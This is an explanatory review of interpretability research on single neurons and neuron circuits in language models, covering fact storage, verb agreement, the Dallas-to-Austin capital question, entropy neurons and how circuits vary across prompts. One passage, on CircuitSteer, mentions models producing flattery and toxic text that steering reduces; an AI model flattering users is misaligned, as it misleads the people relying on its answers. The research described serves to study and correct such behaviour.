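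Tests on current models also involve far more than four neurons. *ACE* (2025) reports that setting the most important 1% of neurons to zero in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, which means thousands of neurons in each model, cut accuracy on a group of related facts by over 90%. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) tested tasks rather than single facts, and found that accuracy began to fall after 10 to 100 neurons were removed from Llama 3.1 8B, but only at around 1,000 in Olmo 3 7B.

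The most direct evidence on how current models retrieve a fact comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject's name before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed the layers outside the set activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers. For most facts, the smallest set had several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one other set also worked. This alternative set usually had more layers, and deeper ones, than the set the model normally uses, so it shows what the model can do when some of its usual layers are unavailable.

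This may explain why editing works in so many places. If retrieving a fact takes several steps, an edit can succeed by interfering with any necessary step. Hochman and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they studied whole layers, so single neurons could still be responsible for much of each step.

Single neurons can strongly influence whether a model states a fact, at least for some facts and some models, but the claim that about four neurons store a fact has not held up. The clearest problem is that the same neurons don't serve every wording of a fact. There is also evidence that the model can get the answer by other routes. A larger group of neurons may still add most of the information about a fact. To support this, researchers would have to show that the answer can be read from the residual stream just after those neurons act but not just before. They would also have to show that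 removing the neurons stops the model from giving the answer, however the question is worded, while it still knows the capitals of other countries.

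## From active neurons to circuits: verb agreement and state capitals

Studies of knowledge neurons altered a few neurons and measured how the answer changed. Circuit tracing instead starts from an answer and works back through the network to find the components that produced it. Most researchers have traced circuits over whole layers and attention heads, or over the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because they expected single neurons to mix too many meanings. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues challenged this expectation by finding circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were about as small and accurate as circuits of SAE features. Their tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and naming the capital of the state that contains a given city.

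### Tracing a verb back to its neurons

After "The secretaries near the cars", the next verb should be "have", not "has". The agreement benchmark has four sentence patterns of this kind. Each prompt is paired with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, in this case "The secretary near the cars". For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

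Let $m$ be the model's score for "have" minus its score for "has". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and store every neuron's activation at every token.
2. Work backward from $m$, layer by layer, to get its gradient with respect to each activation.
3. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, $a_j$ and $a'_j$.
4. Average the results over the 300 pairs, rank the neurons, and keep the top $k$ as the circuit.

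A neuron's score on one pair is therefore

$$\mathrm{score}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 3 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular one, and its gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron whose gradient is zero scores 0, however much its activation changes.

A gradient at one point can mislead, so researchers often use integrated gradients, the method used to find knowledge neurons. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes here, while relevance patching (RelP) needs one and gave Arora and colleagues better results. RelP keeps the attention weights, the number each normalization step divides by, and the curved part of each neuron's gate fixed at their values on the prompt, so only sums and products remain.

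RelP also needs a correction for gated neurons. If the gate's sum is 3 and the value's sum is 2, the activation is 3 × 0.95 × 2, or 5.7, where 0.95 is the factor that RelP holds fixed. Both sums depend on the input, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts the 5.7 twice and gives 11.4. RelP halves the gradient so that the neurons' shares add up to the right total. The simplification affects only the scoring, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the unaltered model.

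### Keeping only the circuit, then removing it

The first test keeps the circuit's neurons working and sets all the others to their average activations. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m_{\text{full}}$ comes from the whole model and $m_{\text{none}}$ from a model with every neuron at its average. Suppose the full model's difference is 4.0, the fully averaged model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 3.8. The faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94.

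The second test does the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others unchanged. If $m$ falls to 0.7, the same formula gives 0.06. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. The second test is necessary because a circuit can be enough to do a task even when the rest of the model can also do it without the circuit.

Around a hundred neurons were enough to control verb agreement, and with about 200 both scores were nearly perfect. A neuron that is in the circuit at two different tokens counts twice. A five-word prompt has about 2.3 million neuron-token pairs in this model, so the larger circuit contains roughly one in 11,000 of them.

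This result has three limits. The tests covered only neurons, so the attention heads kept working throughout. Arora and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence pattern and averaged the scores, which doesn't show that the same 200 neurons serve all four patterns. The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness just over 80%.

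The neurons' positions suggest a sensible mechanism. In prompts like the one about the secretaries, the important neurons at the subject and the word after it are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. At the last word before the verb, they are in the final layers and track the form of the verb. Among the middle-layer neurons, neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, including English acronyms like "EVs". Transluce's automatic description of the same activations mentions "words indicating qualities or categories". The better label, plural nouns, came from people who read the texts that activated the neuron most, already knowing that it mattered for number. That knowledge helped them, but it could also have led them to see plurals when the pattern was something else.

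### Neurons compared with SAE features

Earlier comparisons favored SAE features partly because they treated each coordinate of the MLP block's output vector as a neuron, even though thousands of neurons' contributions overlap in that vector. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the block mixes them, and got circuits about 100 times smaller for the same accuracy. With integrated gradients, neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features, but RelP closed the gap. In two Gemma 2 models, tested only with integrated gradients, neurons came close to SAE features.

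SAEs have a further disadvantage here. They reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, so a circuit built from SAE features, unlike one built from neurons, can include the part they miss as an extra "error" member that no one can interpret.

The researchers also call RelP the best method on a public benchmark of circuit discovery, but this is generous because its average error there was 0.08, the same as that of an older, simpler gradient method. The benchmark uses attention heads and whole layers, so it provides little evidence about RelP's advantage on neurons.

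Many learned features may essentially be single neurons. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, learns to reproduce what an MLP block computes using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for features whose input and output weights both match those of a single neuron, with a cosine above 0.7. In late layers, such features accounted for over half of all feature activations. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the matches are not exact, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero. The remaining features capture structure that single neurons don't, and the study calls for better ways to trace it.

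Even with learned features, researchers still need to test whether the model uses what a unit responds to. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced agreement with SAEs in Pythia-70M and found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb. When they removed the features that affect the verb from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. The corresponding "singular" features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

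### How the model gets from Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Arora and colleagues traced this question, one of 50 of the same form, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They had no partner prompt, so they multiplied each gradient by the activation itself. They started from the combined score of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it.

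This left 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, sorted them into six groups, and steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

| Group | Neurons | What one of them responds to | Top answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Places in Texas | Changed |
| State | 6 | Statehood | Did not change |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Changed to another state's capital |
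| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. | Changed |
| Say a capital | 4 | "Is" in statements about state capitals | Changed |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" | Changed |

Recording alone would have shown that "Texas" neurons are active on a question that never mentions Texas, but not that the model uses the state to find the answer. The same neurons might well be active on a question about Dallas's football team, where the state is irrelevant.

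The circuit adds information about what activates the Texas neurons and what they affect. The gradient method also works between neurons, so it can estimate, for example, how much of a Texas neuron's activation comes directly from a Dallas neuron. The layers fit the expected order, with the Dallas neurons in layers 0 and 5, the Texas neurons in layers 6 and 21, and the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31.

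The researchers then used steering to test whether the answer depends on the Texas neurons. When they suppressed these neurons, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. General damage to the model could also cause a wrong answer, but it would be unlikely to produce another state's capital. So the model uses the state as an intermediate step, at least in part.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group. By varying this neuron's activation alone, between zero and twice its normal value, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The model would then answer "Texas", for example, as if it had completed the first step and skipped the second.

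The six neurons in the "state" group were active, had suitable descriptions and passed the attribution threshold, yet steering them did not change the model's top answer. Their effect may be too weak to change it, or other neurons may compensate.

The account also covers only 23 neurons, 9% of those that passed the threshold. The researchers chose these 23 because their descriptions made sense, and had removed 12 others by hand because they were active on every task. They chose the steering strength separately for each group and relied on steering rather than the keep-and-remove test they used for agreement. The six groups do match those Anthropic researchers found with learned features in a different model, so they are less likely to be only a result of which neurons were chosen.

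Addition gives a clearer example of how descriptions of a neuron's top texts can miss its role. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron separated sums ending in 7 from the rest with an AUROC of 0.99, but its automatic description mentions years such as 2017 in texts about American presidents. Another neuron, with an AUROC of 0.999 for sums ending in 1, has a description about the word "and" before lists. As a control, they searched for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by numbers other than 10. They found clear examples only for 2 and 5, which divide 10, so the search doesn't find every pattern it is used to look for.

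### Neurons that change confidence

Some important neurons don't represent a concept. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which change how concentrated a model's next-word probabilities are but barely affect which word is most likely.

These neurons work through the last normalization step. Before a model turns its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the vector's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the scores of any word. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely into these dimensions. This makes the vector longer, so the normalization step divides by a larger number and every score shrinks.

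For example, suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3. A neuron adds 5.2 at a right angle to it, so the total length becomes 6, the square root of 3² + 5.2². After normalization, the scores are half what they would be without the neuron. If three words would have had scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities would have been 87%, 12% and 2%. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the model is much less confident.

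To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activations twice, once letting the normalization divisor change and once holding it at its original value. For 100 random neurons in the last layer, the effect on the model's loss was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and LLaMA families.

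Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly raises the model's loss when its predictions are right and prevents very large losses when they are confidently wrong. Researchers gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy, on which its predictions become very confident. When they kept the neuron from rising above its pre-copy average during the copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activation. Someone who read only the texts that activate the neuron might call it a neuron for repeated text and miss its effect on the output.

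The paper also describes "token frequency neurons", which move the model's predictions toward or away from each word's overall frequency. Their effect is spread over the whole vocabulary, so no single word or topic describes it.

RelP underestimates the effects of entropy neurons. It holds the normalization divisor fixed, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing that divisor. An entropy neuron in the last layer should therefore score close to zero, even when setting it to its average would clearly change the model's predictions. Tests on the unaltered model can show that a circuit is incomplete, but not which neurons are missing.

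### Attention and combinations of neurons

RelP also holds the attention weights fixed. In the Dallas question, attention has to move information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, where the model writes the answer. A neuron circuit can include the effect of this transfer, but not why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than "capital".

Naming attention heads one at a time would not fill the gap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that heads also respond to several unrelated things and that their attention patterns are often misleading.

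Combinations of neurons are also hard to study, because each score measures one neuron's contribution while the others stay as they were on that prompt. If two neurons matter only together, their scores can show that both contributed, but not that either would have been useless alone. Steering groups of neurons tests some combinations, but people choose the groups, usually by similar descriptions. Neurons with different descriptions may work together just as closely.

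### Different prompts, different circuits

Three studies measured how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They traced connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, not between single neurons, so their figures may not apply exactly to neuron circuits.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. The tasks included verb agreement. The average overlap between two circuits, measured the same way as for the language neurons, was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap would share 72% of their connections. On average, a circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs. Results were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small.

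Some of this instability comes from the method and some from the model. Even when the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With a common gradient approximation, the standard deviation was larger than the average. Circuit size also affects the overlap. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, many circuits had only 3 to 30 connections, and replacing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75. The researchers suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

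A better scoring method can reduce this kind of variation, but not the effect of wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced agreement in GPT-2 Small separately for each of 1,000 prompts written in different sentence patterns. The circuits fell into two groups that had almost nothing in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones when applied to another prompt. The 200 neurons that handle agreement in one sentence pattern may therefore be a poor guide to agreement in another.

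This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing prompts changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.80. But they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and the effect of wording probably varies by task.

Training a model with few connections did not solve the problem either. In OpenAI's sparse models, circuits for different wordings of the same task overlapped more as the models became sparser. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same few parts for every task.

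Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a circuit can have high faithfulness even when it mixes different mechanisms. They combined two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the model's connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
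|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as the separate ones on both tasks, although the two tasks clearly use different connections. A researcher who thought the prompts were all one task would not discover the mistake from these scores.

The same can happen within a single task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. The circuit for each variant also worked on the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. To address this, the researchers group prompts by which connections matter on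 each one, then find a circuit for each group.

An unstable circuit can still be useful for steering. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and used them to reduce toxic text and flattery. With new example prompts, the circuits' connections had an overlap of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for flattery. But the steering directions and their effect on the model hardly changed, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.97 for the directions. Each direction is an average over many features, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. Successful steering therefore doesn't confirm the details of a circuit.

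### Backup components and cost

A component that contributes only when another one fails will get little or no credit in a normal run. Removing the circuit can expose such a backup, because the model will still give the right answer. For agreement, removing about 200 neurons eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, so the remaining neurons had no good substitute. The capital circuit was not tested this way, and earlier work on facts found that Llama 3.1 8B can often use a second set of layers when some of its usual ones are unavailable.

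Measuring the effect of every connection between neurons exactly takes too much computation. Méloux and colleagues count two model runs per connection per prompt, so testing the 500,000 possible connections among 1,000 neurons on 300 prompts would take 300 million runs. Using gradients avoids most of this computation, and a neuron circuit needs no SAE. But the researchers' code computes connections one after another, which uses the hardware inefficiently.

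Human attention is the scarcer resource, since someone has to make sense of 257 neurons for one question about Dallas. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, automates this work by tracing the neurons, grouping those that play similar roles, and having a language model describe each group. Each circuit then takes less effort to interpret, but a researcher who wants to know how a model handles verb agreement or state capitals in general still has to trace many prompts and check how similar their circuits are.
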